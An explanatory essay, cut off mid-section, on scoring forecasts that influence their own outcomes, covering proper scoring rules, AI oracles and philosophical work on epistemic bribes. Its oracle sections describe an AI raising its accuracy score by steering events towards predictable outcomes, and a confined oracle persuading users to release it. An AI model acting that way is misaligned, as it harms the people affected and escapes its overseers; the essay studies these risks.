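# Scoring AI predictions without rewarding their effects on the world

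## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 (it cannot happen) and 1 (it is certain to happen). Weather services, banks, hospitals and prediction websites routinely issue such forecasts, and machine-learning models produce many of them. To judge a forecaster or train a model, people compare its forecasts with what happened and score their accuracy. But people also act on forecasts, and their actions can change the event. A forecaster can therefore raise its score either by describing the world better or by pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Anyone who wants to rely on AI predictions needs a way to reward the first without also rewarding the second.

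### Scoring a forecast that leaves the event alone

One outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 0.7 was right, because the event either happens or it doesn't. Forecasters therefore use a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The review *Forecasting* (2020) credits the idea to a 1950 paper by Brier in meteorology, and businesses have since adopted it. The Brier score codes the outcome y as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and gives a forecast p the score −(p − y)². A forecast of 0.7 scores −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so the same forecast scores −0.36 or −1.20. Under both formulas, higher is better and zero is perfect. The log score penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, and a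 forecaster who gives probability 0 to an event that then happens scores minus infinity. Developers train large language models by minimising a loss that is the log score with its sign reversed.

Suppose an event has a fixed chance of 0.7 and the forecaster knows it. What should the forecaster report? Under the Brier score, the average result of reporting p is

−[0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²] = −0.21 − (p − 0.7)².

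The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second penalizes any departure from 0.7, so the best report is 0.7. The same is true under the log score. Under a cruder rule, which awards p points if the event happens and 1 − p if it does not, the best report is 1.

| Report | Average Brier score | Average log score | Average under the crude rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
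| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

The crude rule of giving more points for more confidence in the right outcome encourages forecasters to claim certainty. The Brier and log scores avoid this because they are proper. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) defines a score as proper if reporting the true probabilities maximises the expected score. Let S(p, q) be the average score of a report p when the chance is q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) is at least as large as S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if it is larger whenever p differs from q. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus illustrates this with the chance that a die shows a six. Forecasts of 5%, 17% and 30% average −0.54, −0.45 and −0.51 under the log score, so the best forecast is the true probability of about 17%.

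*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule then used by Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other platforms built by Cultivate Labs was not proper, so a forecaster with correct beliefs could sometimes gain by reporting something else.

Even a proper rule rests on an assumption, which the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote down early. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled his 1956 paper "Measures of the Value of Information". In the paper, a client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, and needs a payment formula that makes him report the probabilities he really holds. The client also wants the weatherman to carry out the experiments the client would choose, given that each one costs the weatherman something. McCarthy's solution amounted to selling the weatherman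 the client's business and adding a fair side bet on the weather.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes the fourth condition McCarthy listed, that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays him can influence the event. A weatherman's contract can give him a financial stake in rain, but this does no harm because he cannot make it rain. If a forecaster's words could affect the outcome, the same contract would give him a reason to influence it.

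### When readers respond

Outside meteorology, forecasts often affect the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) opens with a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost can bring on the default. The paper also describes hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient then dies, the model appears accurate. Other forecasts prevent the outcomes they predict. If a model flags a discharged patient as likely to return to hospital, and staff respond with extra care that keeps the patient well, the forecast turns out wrong because it prompted that care.

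The usual name for a forecast of this kind is *performative*: its publication changes the probability of what it forecasts. A simple invented case is enough to work with. An AI publishes the probability p of a fuel shortage next week. Readers who fear a shortage fill their tanks, which makes one more likely. If nobody reads a forecast, the chance of a shortage is 0.50. If the AI publishes p, the chance becomes

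f(p) = 0.42 + 0.4p.

The *response function* f maps each published probability to the chance that the event then happens. In this case, raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the chance of a shortage by four percentage points.

| Published forecast p | Chance of a shortage f(p) | Error f(p) − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | −0.12 |

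If an AI correctly works out that the chance is 0.50 without a forecast and then publishes 0.50, it will be wrong by 12 points, because publication lifts the chance to 0.62. A forecast of 0.90 alarms people, but the resulting chance is only 0.78. A published forecast p is correct when it equals f(p), the chance after publication. Such a forecast is called a *fixed point* of the response function. Here p = 0.42 + 0.4p, so 0.6p = 0.42 and p = 0.70. No other value works, because the error is always 0.6 × (0.70 − p). Boeken and colleagues trace the idea to 1954 papers by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon, well before anyone applied it to AI.

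The fixed point can be far from what would have happened without a forecast. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) imagined companies whose profit, once investors and customers have seen a prediction, equals 70% of what it would have been without one plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made a profit of 6, publishing a prediction of 6 raises its profit to 7.8. The prediction that comes true is 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5), which is 75% more than the company would have made without a prediction.

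The fuel example is also unusually simple because it has exactly one fixed point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes when this happens. If f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the chance jump, at least one fixed point exists. If f is also never steeper than some slope below 1, there is only one, as in the fuel example, where the slope is 0.4 throughout.

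Their own example, a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, has more than one accurate forecast. With the response function f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), publishing a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 makes the probability of a run equal to the forecast. The same bank with the same depositors can therefore be unlikely or very likely to suffer a run, depending on which forecast the newspaper publishes.

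At the other extreme, there may be no correct forecast. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a Covid-19 wave exceeds one half. Distancing prevents the wave, and without it the wave is certain. Any forecast above one half therefore makes the actual probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1.

The argument for proper scoring also fails in these cases. In the earlier calculation, the chance of the event stayed at 0.7 whatever the forecaster reported. When the chance is f(p), changing the report p changes both the chance of the event and how well the report matches the outcome. "Report what you believe" is no longer a complete instruction, because what the forecaster should believe depends on what it reports. The forecast that scores best also may not be a fixed point, where f(p) = p.

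### Accurate answers and disinterested predictors

A reader of the fuel forecast might want a number that is still right after everyone has read it. Oesterheld and colleagues use this as their standard of honesty because a reader can conclude nothing from a forecast p if f(p) may lie anywhere relative to p, whereas a forecast at or near a fixed point can guide a decision. A reader might instead want a predictor that has no stake in whether the pumps run dry and would never choose its answer for the effects that answer will have.

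An accurate forecast can still do harm. In the bank run example, an AI that publishes 0.9 is exactly as accurate as one that publishes 0.1, but it may have helped to ruin a bank. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that we might care about more than whether a forecast is a fixed point, and that ideally a very capable system would not think about how to influence the world at all.

That ideal comes from work on *oracles*, AI systems whose only action is to answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early treatment, contrasts them with AI systems that pursue goals in the world by themselves. Part of the case for oracles there is political. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build different values into an autonomous AI, but they could all agree on what a safe oracle is: a system that stays confined and answers accurately. The same paper doubts that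 confinement is enough. An oracle far cleverer than its users might talk them into releasing it, and even one limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" could still steer people by what it answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke put the difficulty at its barest. Assume that the confinement is perfect, so that the AI can affect the world only through its answers; it can still affect the world through its answers. (Their main remedy is to reward an oracle only for answers that nobody reads.)

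An oracle rewarded purely for accuracy could still have a use for this influence, because its expected Brier score is better when the outcome is more predictable. An honest forecaster facing a fixed chance q loses q(1 − q) on average, which is 0.25 when q is 0.5, 0.21 when q is 0.7, 0.09 when q is 0.9 and zero when the event is certain. For a weatherman these differences are luck, since some weeks are harder to forecast, but they give a forecaster that can move q an incentive to push it towards certainty. If the fuel AI could word its bulletin so alarmingly that a shortage became 95% likely, and then forecast 0.95, its average loss would fall from 0.21 to under 0.05. It would have improved its accuracy record by making more drivers find the pumps empty.

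A different proper score would not remove the slope. A theorem of Gneiting and Raftery, which Oesterheld and colleagues use, implies that an honest forecaster's average score under any strictly proper rule is a strictly convex function of the chance. For a yes-or-no event, the graph of this function curves upwards, so it cannot be flat, and its highest point is at one end or the other, where the outcome is certain.

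In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein imagine an oracle that can choose between two fixed points. If it says A has an 80% chance, A will have an 80% chance, and if it says 30%, the chance will be 30%. An oracle that maximises its expected score picks the first, whether or not A is good for anyone, because an 80–20 event is easier to predict than a 70–30 one. They suggest that, because life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones where humans are dead or under the control of a hostile AI. That is conjecture about systems much more powerful than a fuel forecaster, but the incentive follows from the arithmetic of scoring and is present at any level of ability once the answers affect the outcome.

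A trained system may or may not act on this incentive. If developers train a model on historical records, its predictions cannot have affected the recorded outcomes. A model that reports its estimates therefore behaves the same throughout training as one that works out which report will score best. Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect the first kind, since the second must do everything the first does plus a further calculation that doesn't improve its score during training. They offer this as a plausible guess, and training scores alone could not confirm it.

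One possible response is to ask the oracle for the best fixed point, such as the calm bank or the cheaper fuel. Hudson and Treutlein reject this because choosing the best one requires knowing what is best for people, and oracles were attractive because nobody had to solve that problem first. They instead propose an oracle that ignores the consequences of its prediction when choosing it. They call such an oracle *consequence-blind*, and one that weighs those consequences *consequence-aware*. A consequence-blind oracle treats the rest of the world as constant, so it has one valid answer and no incentive to steer events.

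"Consequence-blind" describes how a predictor chooses its answers, but it can also describe how people score or train one. Scoring is consequence-blind if the predictor gains nothing from the effects of its answers. Developers control the scoring directly but shape the predictor's reasoning only through it, so a predictor scored this way might still consider those effects when choosing its answers. Hudson and Treutlein thought that an oracle blind to every effect of its predictions would be ideal for safety but was unlikely to arise by default, and they knew of no way to structure training that would make it more likely.

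## Deciding whether a belief may be judged by its effects

An oracle that ignores the effects of its answers and one that considers them may both aim at accuracy. The difference is whether an answer should get credit for accuracy that it causes. Philosophers debate the same question about people. They disagree about whether someone has a reason to hold a belief if holding it would make that belief, or their other beliefs, more accurate.

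*Epistemic consequentialists* think a belief may be judged by its effects, as consequentialists in ethics judge actions by the good they lead to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*, they hold that whether a belief is justified or rational depends on how well it promotes some good, such as truth. *Accuracy and the Imps* (Joyce and Weatherson 2019) gives a version precise enough to test. If a person knows that a change in her overall state of belief would make it more accurate, and she is able to make the change, she should. *Epistemic non-consequentialists* hold instead that a belief should be judged by the evidence for its content, however accurate the results of holding it would be.

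The two views usually agree on what to believe. If the evidence puts the chance of rain at 0.7, then a *credence* (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.7 fits the evidence and also has the best expected score under any strictly proper rule. Some consequentialists have built a research programme on this agreement, called accuracy-first epistemology, which tries to derive all the rules of rational belief from the aim of accuracy. In an example from Joyce and Weatherson, a forecaster has credence 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. Whether or not it rains, one credence will be off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, for an average squared error of 0.26. Moving both to 0.5 would guarantee an error of 0.25. Accuracy-first philosophers take this guaranteed loss of accuracy as the reason credences must obey the laws of probability.

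Derivations like this one assume that beliefs don't affect the facts. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein (2017) trace this assumption to Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory. To illustrate what happens when it fails, they describe a person deciding whether to turn on the oven. Leaving it off saves gas whether she eats heartily tonight or goes hungry. If she treats whether she eats as a fixed fact, leaving the oven off always looks better, so she goes hungry every evening.

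### Four people whose beliefs move the facts

In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), the philosopher Hilary Greaves dropped the assumption and asked what a person who cared only about accuracy should believe. Konek and Levinstein work through three of her cases using the Brier penalty, which is the squared distance between a credence and the truth.

**Promotion.** Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, and Alice cannot hide what she thinks. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x, so a credence of 0.9 gives her a chance of 0.1. Her expected penalty is (1 − x)³ + x³, which is lowest at 0.5. That is also the only credence that matches the chance it produces, so the most accurate credence is the one her evidence supports.

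In the case called Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will clear it is x, his chance of clearing it is also x. Any credence he adopts will therefore match his chance, and nothing in his evidence could show it to be wrong. But his expected penalty for inaccuracy is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at a credence of one half and zero at either extreme. If Bob wanted only to be accurate, he would make himself certain, and he wouldn't care whether he was certain of landing safely or of falling. The fuel forecaster had a similar incentive to make a shortage more likely.

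In the case called Imps, Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − x/2. If she fully believes what she sees (x = 1), each comes out with chance 1/2. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her (x = 0), all ten are certain to come out, and she can predict every one of them correctly.

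Suppose she sets her credence in each of the ten to the chance that results. Her expected total penalty is

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

If she denies that the child is there, her penalty is 1, all from one flagrant error. If she believes the truth, her penalty is 2.5, because she is half a unit from the truth on each of ten propositions, and each adds 0.25.

| Credence x | Promotion | Leap | Imps (total) |
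|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.50 |

Greaves calls the offer an epistemic bribe. A predictor that deliberately gives one bad answer to make its later questions easier would be taking the same kind of bribe. With four children in the summerhouse, Emily's total is 1 whatever she believes. She does best to believe her eyes if there are fewer than four, and to take the bribe if there are more.

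The choice of score also matters, but it doesn't remove the problem. Under the log score, a credence of 0 in a truth carries an infinite penalty, so Emily would do badly to deny the truth outright. But a credence of 0.05 gives her an expected total penalty of about 4.2, compared with 6.9 if she fully believes the truth. Konek and Levinstein point out that for any measure of accuracy, someone can construct a case in which lowering one's credence in a truth improves the expected total score.

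A consequentialist might hope that a better theory of decision would give the right verdict about Emily. Decision theorists disagree about how to count the results of an act when the act and the facts are connected. *Evidential* decision theorists ask how likely each outcome is given that the person performs the act, while *causal* decision theorists ask how likely the act would make it. The two theories give different verdicts when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

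Evidential and causal theorists disagree about Greaves's fourth case, **Embezzlement**. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has stolen funds. The colleague is good at predicting what Charlie believes, and he had access to some files before she read them. If he predicted that her credence in his guilt would be x, there is a chance x that he scrambled the files, making each statement in them as likely to be false as true. Otherwise every statement is true. Given a credence of x in his guilt, each statement is therefore true with probability 1 − x/2, exactly as in Imps, and with ten statements the penalties are the same too. An evidential theorist who cares only about accuracy must tell Charlie to believe her colleague is innocent, since that belief would be evidence that he left the files alone. A causal theorist replies that he has already either scrambled them or left them alone.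 Her belief can't change that now, so denying his guilt would add an error without making the files any more accurate.

The causal theory thus avoids the bribe in Embezzlement, but not the one in Imps, where Emily's belief does cause the children to come out. The influence is also causal in Promotion and Leap, so the evidential and causal theories agree there. Both recommend a credence of 0.5 for Alice and of 0 or 1 for Bob. Joyce and Weatherson note that, of Greaves's five cases, only Imps is a problem for every form of consequentialism she discusses. Greaves accepts that intuitions about Imps are divided. According to Konek and Levinstein, she still concludes that either rational belief is not a matter of consequences at all, or at least the most popular consequentialist theory, accuracy-first epistemology, cannot capture what we ordinarily mean by rational belief.

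### Trading one proposition against another

Critics of utilitarianism have long complained that it ignores the separateness of persons, because it lets a large enough benefit to some people justify harm to someone else. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, makes a similar complaint about theories that ground what we ought to believe in the value of cognitive states such as true belief, which is that they allow implausible trade-offs between propositions. In a passage that Joyce and Weatherson quote, Berker states the general rule that the standing of a belief in one proposition does not depend on whether it helps to produce true beliefs in *other* propositions.

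The rule resolves the Imps case. The only reason for Emily to deny that the visible child is there is that doing so improves her ten other beliefs, so her denial is unjustified however many children are in the summerhouse.

A ban on trading between propositions does not cover Leap, because Bob has only one proposition to think about and his certainty makes that same belief more accurate. A wider argument in Berker's *The Rejection of Epistemic Consequentialism* (2013) might cover it. Berker objects to judging a belief by what it helps bring about, and holds that justification depends instead on how things appear, what the evidence is, or how well a person's beliefs cohere. That would rule out raising one's confidence to get a better score, but it would not tell Bob how confident to be, since his evidence about the jump depends on the confidence he already has.

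Joyce and Weatherson think Berker's rule forbids too much. If the forecaster who gave rain and no rain 0.4 each were advised to move both to 0.5, he could answer that this would make one of his credences less accurate, and that the rule forbids improving the total score at the expense of one proposition. Joyce and Weatherson think he ought to take the advice, and they suspect that anyone who sides with him must give up every argument that credences should obey the laws of probability. They seem right that he should take the advice. Their suspicion is less convincing, because Berker's sideways-looking norms include coherence, so someone could fault the forecaster for incoherence without mentioning his total score.

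Joyce and Weatherson's main contribution is a reply to Imps itself. Greaves counted only Emily's credences in the eleven basic propositions, but they argue that a consequentialist should also count her credences in combinations of them. If Emily takes the bribe, denying that the visible child is there and expecting the other ten to come out, she must also reject "the visible child is there and the first summerhouse child will come out", and must take a view on every other combination. The bribe makes her less accurate about some of these. For example, before the bribe, her credence that the visible child is there if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out is 0.5, which matches the chance. Afterwards her credence is 0 and the chance is 1. She becomes more accurate about other combinations. Her credence that the first two summerhouse children will both come out rises from 0.25 to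 1, and they do both come out.

With eleven yes-or-no facts there are 2,048 possible situations, and 2 to the power 2,048 propositions that can be built out of them. Counting them all reverses the result:

| Average Brier penalty | Emily believes her eyes | Emily takes the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Over the 11 basic propositions | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Over every proposition | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The bribed Emily is certain of one complete situation, in which the visible child is absent and the other ten are out. In the actual situation, all eleven are there. She is completely wrong about the half of all propositions that are true in one of these situations and false in the other. No one with coherent credences can be less accurate. Joyce and Weatherson prove that the truthful Emily is more accurate than the bribed one under any proper score that meets three mild conditions, however many children are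 added.

The theorem has a narrow scope, as they say themselves. It applies when the bribe makes someone *certain* of a falsehood that settles every question at issue. A smaller lie pays even in Imps. Let Emily lower her credence in the visible child to x, expect each of the others with chance q = 1 − x/2, and count every proposition as Joyce and Weatherson require. Her expected average penalty works out as

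¼ [1 − (1 − 2(1 − x)²)(q² + (1 − q)²)¹⁰].

This gives 0.2498 at x = 1 and 0.2485 at x = 0.4. The improvement is tiny, but someone who cared only about accuracy would have to approve of it, even though Emily would be doubting that a child in plain sight is there.

Joyce and Weatherson give a cleaner example of a bribe that isn't blocked. A forecaster knows that one event has a chance of 0.9 and an unrelated one has a chance of 0.5. If she raises her credence in the first to 0.91, the second becomes certain to happen, and she can be certain of it. The change raises her expected penalty on the first event by 0.0001 and lowers it on the second by 0.25. Joyce and Weatherson don't fully answer the problem. They wonder whether anyone could really accept such a deal, and they say, fairly, that approving it seems less outrageous than denying the existence of a child one can see.

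Their defence also depends on scoring every proposition, which nobody does in practice. Meteorologists commonly score rain forecasts one day at a time, and Joyce and Weatherson show that this goes wrong even without imps. Suppose one forecaster correctly expects a single storm in the week and gives Wednesday 75% and Thursday 25%, while another gives every day 0%. If the storm comes on Thursday, the forecaster who expected no storm gets the better total, 1 against 1.125, since lower is better. Their theorem doesn't protect a forecaster scored this way. It doesn't protect Bob either. The only propositions at stake in Leap are that he succeeds, that he fails, and trivial compounds of the two, so extreme credences still score best when all of them are counted.

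### Scoring the state and ignoring the act

Konek and Levinstein instead keep the ordinary measure of accuracy and change what it applies to. They distinguish adopting a credence, which is an act with effects, from having it, which is a state that represents the world well or badly. They argue that Greaves's puzzles arise from confusing the evaluation of the act with the evaluation of the state.

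The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective writes down butter when he buys margarine, the mistake is in her notes. Beliefs are like the detective's notes. A detective who slipped butter into the basket would end up with accurate notes, but she would be doing her job badly.

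The difference shows up in the calculation. Suppose Bob's credence is x, so his chance of success is x. To evaluate the *act* of moving to some other credence y, he lets the chance move with it and gets an expected penalty of y(1 − y), which favours the extremes. To evaluate the *state* of having credence y, he holds the chance at x, where his actual credence has put it, and gets

x(1 − y)² + (1 − x)y² = x(1 − x) + (y − x)².

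The lowest value is at y = x, so whatever Bob's credence is, he has no reason to prefer another. Konek and Levinstein turn this into a test, under which a person is epistemically irrational if, given her evidence, she ought to prefer some other state of belief to her own. Her evidence includes what she believes and how her believing it affects the world.

In Imps, taking the bribe fails the test. An Emily who has taken it knows that the visible child is there and that her denial has made the other ten certain to come out. She ought to prefer being certain of all eleven, which would carry no penalty in the world as it stands. But she cannot reach zero penalty by adopting that state. If she started to believe in the visible child and stayed certain of the other ten, their chances of coming out would each drop to one half, and her expected penalty would rise from 1 to 5. Konek and Levinstein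 accept this result. The test identifies a bad state of belief but does not guarantee that the person can reach a more accurate one.

The fuel forecast separates the two evaluations in the same way. The state test picks 0.70, the only number that equals the chance it produces. Treated as an act, the best answer is to publish 1.0: the chance of a shortage rises to 0.82, and the expected penalty is 0.18 instead of 0.21. (Machine-learning researchers have a matching distinction between stable and optimal predictors.)

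Konek and Levinstein use an analogy with birthday presents to answer the objection that an accuracy-first philosopher shouldn't recommend states that are less accurate than others within reach. You could make sure your partner wants her present by buying socks and slipping her a pill that makes her want socks, which works better than paying attention to her and guessing. But a good present fits the desires she already has, and they say a good credence likewise fits the world, rather than changing the world to fit it.

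Konek and Levinstein face a harder case in a modified version of Promotion, where Alice is sure to get the promotion if her credence that she will get it is below one half, and sure to miss it otherwise. Every credence she could hold then fails the test, because below one half she should prefer to be certain of success, and from one half upwards she should prefer to be certain of failure. The rule about Covid distancing likewise left a forecaster with no correct answer. Konek and Levinstein conclude that the demands of rationality are sometimes impossible to meet because of how the world is, not because of a fault in the demands. An act-based theory does give an answer, a credence of exactly one half, with a penalty of 0.25. Whether that counts in the theory's favour depends on whether one wants a belief or a way to limit the penalty.

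Konek and Levinstein insist that this view is still consequentialist, because the value of accuracy determines which states are rational. Joyce and Weatherson, who prefer the rule of having, right now, the credences that best track the truth, are less sure that the word suits a view in which consequences matter so little. The label matters less than which credences the state test permits. On Promotion, Leap and Imps, it permits only those that a non-consequentialist would accept as fitting the evidence: 0.5 for Alice, anything for Bob, and certainty about the visible child for Emily.

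### Whether a rational person must use a proper score

The calculation that cleared all of Bob's credences used the Brier penalty, but Konek and Levinstein say any strictly proper rule would do. In *When Propriety Is Improper*, Blackwell and Drucker (2017) ask what entitles philosophers to insist on a proper rule.

Blackwell and Drucker separate two requirements that others tend to treat as one. The first, *immodesty*, applies to people. Nobody should have credences that she expects, by her own way of valuing accuracy, to be less accurate than some alternative. David Lewis argued for it by analogy with consumer magazines. If you trust a magazine and it rates a rival above itself, you should switch to the rival. The second requirement, *propriety*, is that every score fit for judging rational credences must be proper. Blackwell and Drucker accept Lewis's argument for immodesty but deny that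 propriety follows. For example, someone might value accuracy by plain distance from the truth, as in the crude rule that rewards overconfidence. At a credence of 0.7, she expects certainty to do better, so she isn't immodest. To become immodest, she could change either her credence or how she values accuracy, and immodesty alone doesn't determine which.

Joyce's well-known argument for propriety is that no acceptable score should count against credences that could be right, and that any coherent set of credences could be right because someone might learn that it matches the objective chances. Blackwell and Drucker reply that some coherent credences could never be right for anyone. For example, a person could be very confident that it is raining *and that she has very low credence that it is raining* without breaking any law of probability. A scientist studying her brain might even find the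 combination likely, but it would still be absurd for her to believe it.

Blackwell and Drucker also raise the case of someone who makes a mistake in updating on new evidence and then notices. Her mistaken credences have the best expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule when she calculates it from those same credences, so by that standard she should keep them. But obviously she should correct the mistake. They say she can treat noticing the mistake as new evidence, and update on it in the normal way, only if she already had views about what to believe after such a mistake, and rationality does not require her to have foreseen it.

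If Blackwell and Drucker are right, the state test's central verdict about Emily still holds, but its central verdict about Bob does not. Emily's evidence settles that the child is there, so any sensible measure favours believing it. But if Bob values accuracy by plain distance, then at a credence of 0.7 he expects a credence of 1 to be closer to the truth, and only at 0, 0.5 or 1 does he not prefer another credence. The claim that every credence is permissible in Leap therefore depends on a choice of score that, according to them, no argument about rationality has yet justified.

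Their larger proposal is to separate working out what follows from a person's aims from judging whether she is justified. Ordinary decision theory takes a person's beliefs and desires as given and works out what they commit her to. It isn't at fault if it implies that a murderous person should kill, because judging the desire is the work of ethics. Epistemic decision theory, they suggest, is related to epistemology in the same way. A calculation showing that Emily gains by denying the child would then show what someone who cared only about accuracy would do, but not whether the denial is justified. This makes Greaves's cases much less troubling, but it also means that the norms of evidence have to come from somewhere other than the score. Proper scores remain useful in practice, because someone who pays for forecasts and wants honest ones needs a proper formula, whatever rational people are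 obliged to value.

### Believing what would be best if believed

Richard Roth thinks the move away from judging beliefs by their consequences has gone too far. In *You should believe and desire what would be best*, a talk at the University of Toronto, Roth (2026) defended a view he calls counterfactualism, that you should believe what it would be best for you to believe, comparing beliefs by how good each would be if you held it.

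The case for judging a belief by its effects begins with beliefs that would become false if held. A detective has overwhelming evidence that his friend Artie is the murderer, but he doesn't believe it and knows he doesn't. The sentence "Artie is the murderer and I don't believe it" is then true and well supported. If he ought to believe whatever his evidence now supports, he ought to believe that sentence, but believing it would make it false. A job candidate has a similar problem when experience shows that he overruns whenever he expects to finish on time and finishes on time whenever he doesn't. Roth argues that what matters in both cases is whether the belief would hold up once formed.

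Roth supports this with a principle he calls normative invariance, adapted from the moral philosopher H. A. Prichard. If you should or may believe something, that must still be true once you believe it. Rules based only on present evidence violate this principle in the Artie case, and he claims that counterfactualism never does.

The proof of that last claim has a debatable step. A bookmaker offers a man a bet that a fair coin will land heads, and will flip it only if he accepts. He accepts and loses, so in hindsight he should have refused. Invariance implies that if he had refused, it would still have been true that he should refuse. But then the bookmaker would not have flipped the coin, and on the usual view there is only an even chance that it would have landed tails if flipped. Roth answers that the probability is 1, by analogy with how we talk about preventing losses, and concedes that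 existing theories of conditional sentences do not predict this.

Roth handles bribes by restricting what counts as "best". Under a principle he calls local value, causing other good beliefs does not make a belief better. Emily should not deny that the child is there, because her denial would be false and go against her evidence, and the ten correct beliefs it would bring about don't count. This is close to Berker's separateness rule, except that Berker would also discount a belief's effect on its own truth, which Roth counts.

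That difference determines the verdict in Leap. Roth uses William James's original version, in which a climber stuck on a precipice will make the jump if he believes he can, and will hesitate and fall if he believes he can't. James wrote, "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself". Each belief would be true if held, and Roth permits both.

The climber in James's story either believes or disbelieves. Greaves's Bob can have any credence in between, and in his case the answer depends on what makes a credence good. If a good credence is one that matches the chances or the evidence, all of Bob's options are equally good. If a good credence is one with a low expected penalty, counterfactualism favours a credence of 0 or 1, as the act-based theory does. Local value keeps a believer from sacrificing one belief for another, but it doesn't prevent a self-fulfilling prophecy like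 Bob's, which involves no other belief. By the same reasoning, counterfactualism would favour publishing 1.0 in the fuel case, since that forecast improves its own score.

Roth also objects that separating states from acts commits Konek and Levinstein to telling the detective that he should believe, though not choose to believe, "Artie is guilty and I don't believe it." This doesn't seem to work as an objection to their test, which evaluates a state as it would be once the detective was in it, including his knowledge of his own beliefs. If he believed the whole sentence, he would know it was false and would prefer another state, so he would fail the test. He passes if he believes that Artie is guilty and therefore rejects the claim that he doesn't believe it.

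Roth's other complaints are stronger. It is not obviously an improvement to say that Emily should *choose to believe* an evident falsehood but should not *believe* it. And if direction of fit protects beliefs from bribes, it does not protect desires, which have the opposite direction. Anyone who accepts this would have to approve of wanting a box of mud because wanting it would lead to many well-aimed desires. Konek and Levinstein offer standards for actions and credences but not for desires, so the extension to desires is Roth's own. Still, it suggests that direction of fit is not the whole reason bribes seem wrong.

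### When the evidence would support several answers

In Leap, the non-consequentialist, the state test and, on one reading, Roth's view all allow Bob to have any credence, because whichever one he had would fit the facts. Looking harder at the evidence will not narrow the choice. If Bob's credence is 0.3, what he knows about himself supports 0.3, and if it were 0.8, that knowledge would support 0.8. So if he follows the evidence, he will just keep the credence he already has.

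The newspaper forecasting a bank run is in the same position, except that only three forecasts (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9) match the chance of a run they produce, rather than a continuum. Breaking the tie by expected accuracy would favor the extremes, even if the newspaper chose only among these three. The expected Brier penalty is 0.24 for the forecast of 0.6 and 0.09 for each of the others, so the newspaper would reject 0.6 and be indifferent between a bank that is probably safe and one that is likely to fail. In Leap, the same tie-break would send Bob back to the extremes.

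Bob could choose among the credences by his wish to survive. Konek and Levinstein would call that a practical reason and would not object to it, since all the credences he is choosing among pass the epistemic test. The newspaper could likewise publish 0.1 because everyone is better off if the bank stays calm. But then somebody has decided which outcome is better, and an oracle was attractive because nobody would have to. If nobody decides, the procedure the forecaster uses to find a forecast consistent with its own effects will determine whether the bank is safe or doomed.

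## Choosing what to hold fixed: stable and optimal predictors

If a predictor's earlier forecasts influenced the outcomes in its training data, its developer has to choose how to compare two candidate predictors, and may do so without noticing. The developer can score each one on the outcomes that it would itself bring about, or score both on the same recorded outcomes. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) named the predictors that these two methods favor. A predictor is *performatively optimal* if it does best when the outcomes change with the predictor. It is *performatively stable* if it does best on the outcomes that its own use produced, with those outcomes held fixed.

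### One loss, computed two ways

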